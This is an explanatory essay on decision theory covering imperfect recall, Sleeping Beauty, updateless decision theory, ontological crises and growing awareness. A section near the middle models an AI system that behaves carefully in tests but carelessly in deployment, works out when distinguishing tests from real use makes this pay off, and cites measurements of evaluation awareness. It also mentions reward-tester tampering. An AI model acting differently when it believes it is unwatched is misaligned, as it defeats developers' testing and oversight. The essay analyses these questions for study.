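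Wyeth and colleagues used these oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem for a very large set of strategies, correcting and extending a 2016 version. The set contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It therefore includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best replies of Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over the whole set. When such agents know the game and repeat it indefinitely, they end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. If A and B play matching pennies for a dollar and care little about the future, each ends up choosing heads with probability close to one half.

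Wyeth and colleagues also covered agents that know neither the game nor who else is playing. These agents use *Thompson sampling*, in which each agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any game that a computer could run, the probability that each agent is playing almost the best possible reply approaches 1. The agents don't need to know at the start that other agents exist.

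These results don't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which relies on exact ties having zero probability. In the new theory, the players' payoffs cannot be randomly shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs through programs that never finish, and can adjust those beliefs until two options are exactly equal in value. The players can then randomise and still be perfectly rational.

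No computer could run an arbitrary reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues showed that some are *limit-computable*. This means a program can produce a series of answers that approaches the oracle's, although nobody can tell at any stage how close it has come. The agents' strategies are limit-computable too. The solution can therefore be approximated, but a practical method would need a much stronger guarantee.

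The theory also requires all the players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is easiest to defend for one agent predicting itself. The assumption matters because many different oracles satisfy the definition, and each gives a different consistent set of expectations. At the El Farol bar, one oracle might lead people to expect a particular group of 59 to attend, and another might lead them to expect a different group. People who consulted different oracles could fill the bar or leave it empty, even though each oracle would have been right if everyone had used it.

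## Choosing without knowing which copy or moment is choosing

A single agent can also fail to coordinate with itself. If it can't tell which moment it is in, it has to guess what it has already done and what it will do next, much as people in the El Farol bar problem have to guess who else will go to the bar. Sleeping Beauty is in this position every time she wakes. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be that the coin landed heads, but it is easier to check whether her bets make or lose money.

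### The absent-minded driver

Economists came to the problem through a story in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*, a term that covers any agent that loses information it once had.

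Suppose first that he can plan only to exit or to drive on. If he plans to exit, he will take the first exit, so he should plan to drive on and accept the motel. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He now wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach a junction. If he then reflects that he would have exited at any earlier junction, he concludes that this must be the first one and that he should drive on after all.

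Randomising helps him, but it does not remove the conflict. Let p be the probability that he drives on at any junction he reaches.

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| Second exit | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Motel | p² | 1 |

The plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so he plans in the bar to drive on two times in three.

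At a junction, he needs a credence for being at the first one. Under his plan he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so the first accounts for 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of his visits. If he is at the first junction, the whole journey is ahead of him and is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Piccione and Rubinstein let him choose p again from this point, with the value

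3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the planned 2/3. He now wants to exit twice as often as he planned. But a driver who uses p = 1/3 on every trip earns only 1 on average, which is less than 4/3. The new choice is also unstable, because a driver who uses p = 1/3 should be 3/4 confident of being at the first junction, and the same calculation then gives p = 1/2. The calculation gives the same p the driver already uses only at p = 4/9, which earns about 1.19 on average.

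Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any inconsistency. In their view, the driver can decide only what to do at the junction he is at. He should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed, and he expects it to follow the plan. If he drives on at the first junction, he will then exit with probability 1/3 and drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His options are therefore worth:

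- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Drive on: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Since neither act is better, he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this solution, calling it the "modified multiself" approach, and had proved that the best advance plan always passes this test.

Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that this was the only reasonable way to think. Aumann and colleagues had said that controlling the other junction from this one would take wizardry. Their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), asked what "mysterious psychic process" could convince the driver that a change of mind now would be a single event, when he will face identical circumstances at the next junction. Each side has a point, because the driver's choice at one junction does not cause his choice at the other but is good evidence about it. Causal and evidential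 decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem for the same reason, though *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that here the two choices are linked only by bad memory, without a predictor.

Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* objects to the way the problem is modelled, arguing that no agent should meet the same decision point twice on one route. The driver then becomes two agents who are equally likely to act first. If they behave alike, they drive on with probability 2/3. But they have another equilibrium, in which one always exits and the other always drives on. Its expected payoff is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which the real driver cannot achieve because he cannot tell which of the two agents he is.

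Piccione and Rubinstein also suggested that the standard theory may not apply. Savage's states must be independent of the agent's acts, but "I am at the second junction" can be true only if the driver drove on at the first.

Even a driver who keeps to his plan values it more on the road. The plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at a junction, so at the junction he would refuse an offer for it that he thought fair in the bar. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann et al., 1997) explains this shift with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car exits at each of two identical junctions with probability 1/2. At the start and at every junction, someone offers the passenger a 30-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance that it will pass both is 1/4, so the ticket loses 5 dollars on average. At a junction, the passenger is 2/3 confident that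 it is the first, so the chance is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the ticket gains 3.33 dollars on average.

The passenger is right to refuse the first ticket and buy the later ones. Half the time, the car takes the first exit and the passenger loses 30 dollars. A quarter of the time, it takes the second exit and the passenger loses 60 dollars on two tickets. A quarter of the time, both tickets win, for a profit of 140 dollars. Buying at every junction gains 5 dollars on average, because the passenger buys more tickets on the trips where the tickets win.

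### Betting in Sleeping Beauty

Sleeping Beauty's wakings have the same structure. Suppose that each time she wakes, she may buy a ticket at price x that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, she buys one ticket and loses x. If it landed tails, she buys two and gains 2(1 − x). On Sunday, she values the policy of always buying at

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so it is worth adopting at any price below 2/3. Once she wakes, her decision depends on both her credence in heads and her decision rule. A causal decision theorist counts only the ticket in front of her. An evidential decision theorist expects to make the same choice at any other waking, so if the coin landed tails, she counts two tickets.

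| Credence in heads | Decision rule | Value of buying | Buys at prices below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Causal | 2/3 − x | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | Evidential | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − 5x/3 | 4/5 |
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

The first two combinations agree with the Sunday plan. An agent using the third counts the second tails waking twice, once in the credence and once in the payoff. An agent using the fourth never counts that waking, so it turns down good tickets priced between 1/2 and 2/3.

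The philosopher Briggs worked out these pairings in 2010 and showed that the mismatched ones lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose tickets cost 0.75, and Beauty has a credence of 1/3 and follows the evidential rule. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays her 0.63 if the coin lands heads and costs her 0.62 if it lands tails. She accepts because she thinks the coin is fair, and she later buys a ticket at every waking. If the coin lands heads, she gains 0.63 on the bet and loses 0.75 on her one ticket. If it lands tails, she loses 0.62 on the bet and gains 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 on her two tickets, so she ends up 0.12 worse off either way.

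Christopher Hitchcock had already found a similar pair of bets against a causal decision theorist with a credence of 1/2. He made sure the bookmaker could not exploit information that Beauty lacks. If a bookmaker offered a bet only on Mondays, Beauty could infer the day from the offer. Hitchcock's bookmaker therefore goes to sleep when Beauty does, wakes on the same schedule with the same memory loss, and must offer the same bet at each awakening.

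These results can't settle which credence is correct, because an agent with either credence can avoid the losses by using the matching decision rule. They do support 1/3 for causal decision theorists. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer found that causal agents with this credence maximise their expected winnings as judged in advance, provided the winnings from different wakings add up, while causal agents with a credence of 1/2 sometimes do not.

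The evidential pairing is less secure. In the version with red and blue paper, a Beauty who counts only facts about the whole world as evidence lowers her credence in heads to 1/3 when she sees red. Her situation on seeing blue would be exactly symmetrical, so she may reasonably expect to make the same choice there. She therefore counts two tickets if the coin landed tails, pays up to 4/5 for each and loses money. Conitzer used this kind of symmetry to construct bets that evidential decision theorists lose whichever credence they start with. An evidential theorist could reply that choices made on different information are separate, but that is hard to defend when the information differs only in the colour of a sheet of paper.

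Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the two successful pairings in 2022 to all problems in which a single agent has imperfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the two rules for forming credences:

- *Generalised thirding*, for causal agents: the probability of being at a given moment is the expected number of visits to that moment, divided by the expected number of visits to all moments that feel the same.
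- *Generalised double halving*, for evidential agents: the probability of a given history is its probability in advance, divided by the advance probability that a moment like this one occurs at all.

The first rule gives the driver the 3/5 that Aumann and colleagues used. Under the second rule, he learns nothing by reaching a junction, since he was certain to reach one. He therefore still values each p at 4p − 3p² and keeps to p = 2/3.

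The best advance plan always passes both tests, but a worse plan can pass them too. Suppose a driver turns left or right at each of two identical junctions and gets 3 for turning right twice, 1 for turning left twice and 0 otherwise. A causal driver who has planned to turn left both times will stick to that plan, because turning right only once would give him 0. An evidential driver with the same plan expects that if he turns right now, he will turn right both times, so he switches and gets 3. But if one junction is red and the other blue, and he treats them as separate choices, the evidential driver can also keep turning left.

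A computer can search for a plan that passes the causal test by making small improvements until none helps. Finding the best plan is much harder. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete even to tell whether some plan reaches a target value or every plan falls short of it by a small fixed margin. No known method is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. An agent in a complicated problem of this kind may therefore have to settle for a plan that it cannot improve by changing one act at a time.

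### Choosing a policy instead of a credence

Beauty and the driver both do well if they carry out the plan they would have made in advance. Under several theories, the agent should therefore choose a policy directly, without first deciding how likely it is to be at each possible moment.

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) proposes that an agent first identify all the decisions produced by the same reasoning as its own, then choose as if it controlled them all together, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. For Beauty, these probabilities are 1/2 each for heads and tails, and she can choose without working out what day it is.

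The agent does have to know what it values. Suppose a fair coin flip creates one copy of a person on heads and two on tails, and each copy can pay x for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. Copies that care about their total winnings value buying at 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so they buy when x is below 2/3, as Beauty does. Copies that care about the average winnings per copy value buying at 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so they buy only when x is below 1/2.

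The two groups of copies bet like people with credences of 1/3 and 1/2 in heads, even though they agree on every fact and probability, so part of the dispute over Sleeping Beauty may be about values. This fits Adlam's claim that purely self-locating credences only encode an agent's goals. Appealing to values is less help to an agent that cares only about itself, because it has to know which winnings will be its own.

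Average concern also makes the price depend on bystanders. Suppose that n further copies, who cannot bet, exist whichever way the coin lands. If the buyers include them in the average, the highest acceptable price becomes 2(n + 1) / (3n + 4). This is 1/2 with no bystanders, 4/7 with one and about 0.66 with a hundred. It is odd that people uninvolved in a bet should make it more attractive. Those who favour average concern can exclude the bystanders, but then they need a rule for who belongs in the average.

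*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies the same idea to every decision. The agent values each possible policy using the probabilities it started with and picks the best. Its observations determine which part of that policy it carries out, but they never change the probabilities it uses to compare policies. The driver, for example, calculates 4p − 3p² wherever he is and drives on with probability 2/3, without using the 3/5.

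In *Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the related view that a decision is the output of a mathematical function, which several physical systems may compute. An agent should ask what would follow if that function gave a different output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor computes the same function to make its forecast, so a different output would change both the agent's act and the contents of the box. The agent therefore takes one box. Unlike simple versions of the evidential rule, functional decision theory does not recommend avoiding an act merely because it would be bad news. Nozick's son can become an academic, because the gene he may have inherited does not compute his decision.

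The functional rule doesn't remove the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. An agent following it must still consider what would happen if its program gave a different output, even when the agent can prove that the program won't. The agent must also know which other systems count as computing its function, which is no easier than knowing which programs count as itself.

Choosing a policy solves an agent's problem of coordinating with itself, but not the problem of coordinating with other agents. Each agent's best policy depends on the policies the others adopt, so two updateless agents with different goals can still face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose their policies.

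### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov described the strongest case against updateless decision theory. A completely reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, the predictor explains these rules and asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

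Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, so an updateless agent pays. But the agent now knows that the coin landed tails. Paying will neither bring it anything nor be evidence that anything good will happen, so it should refuse under both the causal and evidential rules. Beauty's tickets are different, because when she buys one at a bad moment, the same policy earns her money at another moment in the same world. In counterfactual mugging, the only gain is in a world that the agent knows is not real. To many people, giving up 100 dollars for such a world looks like a mistake.

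Defenders of paying reply that any agent would have wanted to commit itself before the toss. They argue that an agent that would have signed a contract to pay should pay without one. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz uses "Dynamic Consistency" for the principle that it is rational to choose a plan in advance exactly when it is rational to carry it out step by step. In the mugging, an agent that would plan to pay but then refuse violates this principle.

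DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, answered that if a policy of this kind is best in advance, a causal decision theorist can also commit to it in advance. Such an agent gets the benefits of commitment without believing that paying is right in every case. This is a good reply for agents that foresee the problem, but it doesn't cover agents that first hear of the predictor after the coin has landed, or that did not exist when the predictor tossed it. They would have to honour a commitment they never had a chance to make, and the value of having made it is a weak reason to honour it.

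Another defence denies that the agent knows how the coin landed. To forecast what the agent would do, the predictor may have to run a simulation in which the agent hears that the coin landed tails. The agent that hears this can't tell whether it is real or part of the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this idea for Newcomb's problem. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is in the predictor's simulation, and it cares about the real agent's money, then taking one box is better by

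1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars

even under the causal rule. In the simulation its choice fills the box, and outside the simulation it gives up only 1,000 dollars. The same argument favours paying the mugger. With an even chance of being simulated, the agent values paying at 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, exactly as it did in advance.

When the predictor in Newcomb's problem is less reliable, the agent's credence that it is a simulation can depend on how it would answer the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails and guesses at random on heads. The agent then makes one choice after heads and two after tails. It should be 1/3 confident that it is the simulation if it follows the reasoning that gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads, or 1/4 confident if it follows the reasoning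 that gives her 1/2. Cooper and colleagues use the first figure, because generalised thirding is the rule that suits causal agents. Taking one box is then better by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about 332,667 dollars.

The method works even when nobody runs a simulation. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, and a drug stops her from remembering the first time. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3. Dorothea can represent this by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each occasion, follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. There are then six imaginary Dorotheas and one real one, so she should assign probability 1/7 to being the real one. With this credence, the causal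 rule allows the policy that is best in advance.

Few people will believe that they probably exist only as part of their sister's deliberations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as it does, but this makes the agent's credence about which one it is look more like a way to get the right answer than a belief about the world. The approach also fails in some cases where another party's behaviour jumps as the agent's policy changes. A predictor creates such a jump if it fills the box only for agents that are completely certain to take one box.

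Even an agent that would pay the mugger has to decide how much of its knowledge to ignore. The best policy is to refuse if the starting probability of heads is below 100 / 10,100, or about 1%, so the answer depends on what the agent believed before it learned anything. If the predictor used the parity of a remote digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that had worked out the digit would have to choose as if it had not, and it is unclear how much other mathematics it should pretend not to know. An agent that updates on everything avoids these questions, but it gives up the 4,950 dollars it could have expected in advance.

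### Being tested or being used

An AI developer may run a system on a simulated task before releasing it, and the released system usually has no memory of the test. Tewolde and colleagues treat the simulated run and the real one as the same agent acting at two moments, with imperfect recall between them. Their other examples include a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious error but may not store information about how well that person drives.

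Suppose that a system can do a task carefully or carelessly. The developer tests it once and releases it only if it is careful. The system values careful use at 4, careless use at 5 and not being released at 0. If it cannot tell the test from real use, it has to be careful with the same probability p in both. Its plan is worth

p × [4p + 5(1 − p)] = 5p − p²

which increases all the way to p = 1. The best plan is always to be careful, although the system would rather be careless in use. The problem is the absent-minded driver's with different payoffs. Being careful corresponds to driving on, failing the test to the first exit, careless use to the second exit and careful use to the motel.

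The calculation during the task gives the same result. A system that plans to always be careful acts once in the test and once in use, so it should assign a credence of 1/2 to being in each. If it treats its other act as fixed, being careful now is worth 4 in both cases, while being careless is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 5 = 2.5.

With one test, always being careful is the best plan if careful use is worth at least half as much to the system as careless use. A system with the driver's original payoffs, 4 for careless use and 1 for careful use, would do best to be careless a third of the time. But it would be careless equally often in the test, so the developer could find out. If the system has to pass k tests, careful use needs to be worth only 1/(k + 1) as much as careless use, so three tests would be enough to make this system careful every time.

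The developer is also an agent and can choose what to test, so the full problem is a game. Ordinary equilibria may not exist in games where players forget. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that equilibria based on Piccione and Rubinstein's "modified multiself" approach always exist in finite games.

This depends on how well the system can distinguish a test from real use. Suppose it gets a clue each time, and the clue is equally reliable in tests and in use. With the payoffs of 4 and 5, always being careful is still the best plan if the clue is right at most 80% of the time. If the clue is right 90% of the time, a system that is careful only when the clue points to a test expects 0.9 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4) = 4.41, which is more than 4. Good test results are then weaker evidence of how the system will behave in use. A system that values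 careful work at least as much as careless work has no reason to vary its behaviour, however good the clue is.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which were tests. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. These scores are not directly comparable with the 80% threshold, because comparing two cases is generally easier than judging one alone.

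Other figures come from what models write during tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In early 2026, the evaluation group Apollo Research found so many such remarks from Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These remarks are an imperfect measure, since a model may suspect a test without writing about it, and writing about it may not change what the model does.

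Models also mistake real use for a test, as one did in Anthropic's security exercise when it took the real internet for a replica. Suppose an attack has a value of 1 in a replica and -100 on the real network. An agent should then attack only if it is more than 99% sure that it is in a replica.

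## Keeping goals when the picture of the world changes

An agent that replaces its whole model of the world can lose its knowledge of what it wants, because its goal refers to things in the old model and the new model may contain nothing that clearly matches them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. In one of its examples, a machine that believes in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum model with no atoms in it, it can no longer tell which states are warm enough.

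### De Blanc's corridor

An agent that never replaces its model of the world avoids this crisis, though it can't learn much. An agent like AIXI also avoids it, because its goal concerns only the rewards it receives, and a reward of 1 is still a reward of 1 under any theory of where it comes from. De Blanc found this second approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal's source.

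De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Let U be the utility of each state in the old model. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a set of probabilities over old states, and the new state inherits the average utility:

U′(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

The difficulty is finding φ. De Blanc considers models with a finite set of hidden states. Each action has a table of probabilities for moving between states, and a further table gives the probability of each observation in each state. A second map, φ⁻¹, translates old states into new ones. A computer searches for the two maps that let each model predict the other's state transitions and observations as accurately as possible. The error for each prediction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × log(p/q), where p is the correct probability and q is the translated one, and it is zero when the two agree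 everywhere.

In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps, got stuck at several different solutions, and after ten runs produced the best of them:

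| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would want. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, reaching the third of four squares. That square is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. Suppose the designer chose it because a charging point stands two steps from the left end. In the new model the charging point is on square 3, but the translated goal sends the agent to square 4. The map preserves how the squares behave, which does not include the designer's reason for choosing one of them.

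The two models also match less closely in the middle. De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but new square 3 has only a 0.276 probability of returning to itself and is more likely to come back as square 2 or square 4. An agent that settled for one of the poorer solutions could end up with yet another goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offers it as a way to start discussion of the subject. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

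### Three definitions of a diamond

Later writers often discuss the problem using the example of an agent that makes diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification* describes giving such a goal to an agent whose models all come from the classical physics of 1900. The real universe has nuclei and quantum mechanics, so the agent's "carbon atom" is not a basic object in it.

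The designers could define the goal over observations, for instance by rewarding the agent whenever a testing device registers a diamond. The goal then stays the same when the agent discovers the nucleus, or changes its model in any other way, because it refers to the device's readings rather than to diamonds. But a common jeweller's tester measures how quickly a stone conducts heat, and it also registers moissanite, a compound of silicon and carbon, as diamond. The agent could earn its reward by filling the world with moissanite, or just by wiring the tester to a battery.

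A second approach looks for hidden variables that any good model must contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables. Each agent's variable *mediates* between the observations, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable, whatever it is, determines hers. She has one exactly when hers is also *redundant*, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

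1. Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, since he could not otherwise explain why they are related.
2. If each observation reveals the value of Alice's variable, that value is something they have in common, so Bob's variable determines it.
3. Conversely, Bob might simply use X₁ itself as his variable, or X₂. Alice's guarantee covers both cases only if each observation alone reveals her variable.

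In a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions. Each large region has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the details of one region carry no information about another. De Blanc's machine could therefore keep a goal defined in terms of temperature, because a quantum model that explains the same observations must also determine the temperature. The exact bias of a coin does not meet both conditions. Two batches of 1,000 tosses will usually agree on which side comes up more often, but neither reveals the bias exactly, so a goal that depended on the exact bias would have no guarantee of carrying over to a new model.

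For the diamond agent, let the observations be two chips from one stone. Either chip is enough to show that the stone is diamond, so by steps 1 and 2 every model that fully explains what the chips share must determine this too, whether or not the model includes atoms. The two models need to agree only about the chips. They can disagree about radioactivity, and this leeway matters because an agent usually adopts a new model when it predicts something better. But a chip doesn't show how much diamond there is in the world, and that amount is what the agent is supposed to increase. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that variables meeting both conditions don't always exist, and that the interesting ones usually meet them only approximately.

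The third approach is to find a structure that both models share, as de Blanc's map does. A diamond might be any regular arrangement in which each unit is bonded to four others like it. Silicon crystals also fit that description, so the agent has to match what distinguishes carbon from silicon too. In 1900, chemists could recognise carbon both by its weight and by how it combines with other elements. Carbon-13, which has an extra neutron, combines in the same way but weighs about 8% more. The old goal doesn't specify which property matters, because in the old model the two always occurred together. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has, but only someone who already knows about protons could write that rule. *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* uses carbon-13 as its example of a case too simple to be much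 help. One reason to agree is that everybody already knows the right answer, so it is easy to devise a method that gives it.

The second approach seems the most promising because it fits how people keep their own goals. Jewellers didn't have to rethink their trade when physicists discovered the nucleus. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value belongs to high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, so those values can survive a revolution in physics. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens when the high-level model itself changes radically.

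### Old beliefs and new possibilities

An agent with a new model needs new probabilities as well as a new goal. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, write the rule as

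P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P⁺ is the agent's probability after its awareness has grown, and A and B are simple claims that cannot both be true.

If a cinema-goer thinks tonight's film is a thriller with probability 0.6 or a comedy with probability 0.4, and then realises it might be a drama, one rule is to keep the old ratio of 3 to 2 between thriller and comedy. If drama gets 0.25, thriller gets 0.45 and comedy 0.30. The rule can't also apply to negative claims. Keeping the ratio of "thriller" to "not a thriller", and likewise for comedy, would hold the two at 0.6 and 0.4 and leave nothing for drama. The rule doesn't determine how much probability drama should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that narrows the choice.

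Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that the two of them may be planning your surprise party. An affair should now seem less likely compared with an innocent friendship. Similarly, hearing of special relativity gave physicists a reason to take more seriously the idea that light has the same measured speed for every observer.

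The rule can also fail when the agent only divides its old possibilities more finely. The cinema-goer, whose French and German are poor, realises that some films use harder language than others. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and the cinema-goer associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose the probability of easy language is 0.8, and the probability of a thriller is 0.8 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the ratio of this probability to that of a comedy rises from 1.5 to about 2.6.

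A defender could say that the cinema-goer first noticed the new distinction and kept the old ratio, and then learned something from the distinction. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens to cause this second step, so it looks like an invention to save the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates revising the list of possibilities from extending beliefs to cover the revised list. On this view, philosophers need a theory of how the list is revised before they can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for extending beliefs.

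Some discoveries rule out old possibilities. *Partially Endogenous State Space Expansion Model of Growing Awareness* (Tada, 2026) takes an example from Sherlock Holmes. Watson thinks an intruder may have come even though the dog stayed silent. Once he realises that the dog would have barked at an intruder, the probability of "intruder and silence" must drop to zero, whatever its old ratio to the other possibilities. This counts against the original rule of reverse Bayesianism, but Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) had already generalised the rule to let a discovery eliminate old states. Schipper (2025) showed that an agent with a little doubt about its own starting probabilities may also appear to break the rule. The agent updates several sets of probabilities by reverse Bayesianism and then follows the set it now trusts most, which may not be the one it began with.

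Reverse Bayesianism remains sensible when the new possibility is irrelevant to the old comparison, as Steele and Stefánsson accept. But the rule gives the agent no way to judge whether it is relevant, and it doesn't determine how much the cinema-goer would enjoy a drama.

### What makes the list grow

These rules apply once a new possibility has appeared. Tada's model is also meant to explain when one appears. An agent's *framework* includes its technology, institutions and values, and determines the states the agent can describe and the actions it can take. The framework predicts one outcome for each action. If the actual outcome is different, a mismatch Tada calls *cognitive dissonance*, the agent moves to a richer framework that would have predicted it correctly. Before germ theory, many people believed that cholera spread through the air. That theory predicted that workers in badly infected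 districts would catch it, but the physician John Snow observed that they had not.

Tada proves that the growth eventually stops if there are finitely many states, actions and frameworks, though the agent may still be wrong about situations it has never met. The proof assumes that every more advanced framework corrects every mistake of the one below it. This is a strong assumption, since an advance in shipbuilding, for example, would not have corrected anyone's mistaken beliefs about cholera.

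The trigger in this model works only after a prediction has failed. Tada uses this to explain why Kodak, which invented a digital camera in 1975, went bankrupt in 2012. In Kodak's framework, digital photography was a poor-quality niche, and film sales did not contradict that until it was too late. The growth is also only partly internal, as Tada acknowledges, because the modeller supplies all the frameworks in advance. The model can therefore describe an agent that is unaware of something, but not Keynesian uncertainty, in which nobody could have listed the frameworks beforehand.

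*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) does not assume a complete list of possibilities. A decision tree branches at each choice and each uncertain event. Hammond calls a tree *enlivened* when it gains branches that the agent had not modelled. His example is Odysseus, who must either sail past the island of the Sirens or take a longer route. Suppose arriving late is worth 0, arriving early is worth 1, and dying is worth −50.

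| Tree | What happens near the island | Value of going near |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sailors | they sail past and arrive early | 1 |
| With the Sirens added | they hear the singing, stay and die | −50 |
| With wax added | they block their ears and arrive early | 1 |
| With ropes added | Odysseus, tied to the mast, hears the singing and arrives early | 2 |

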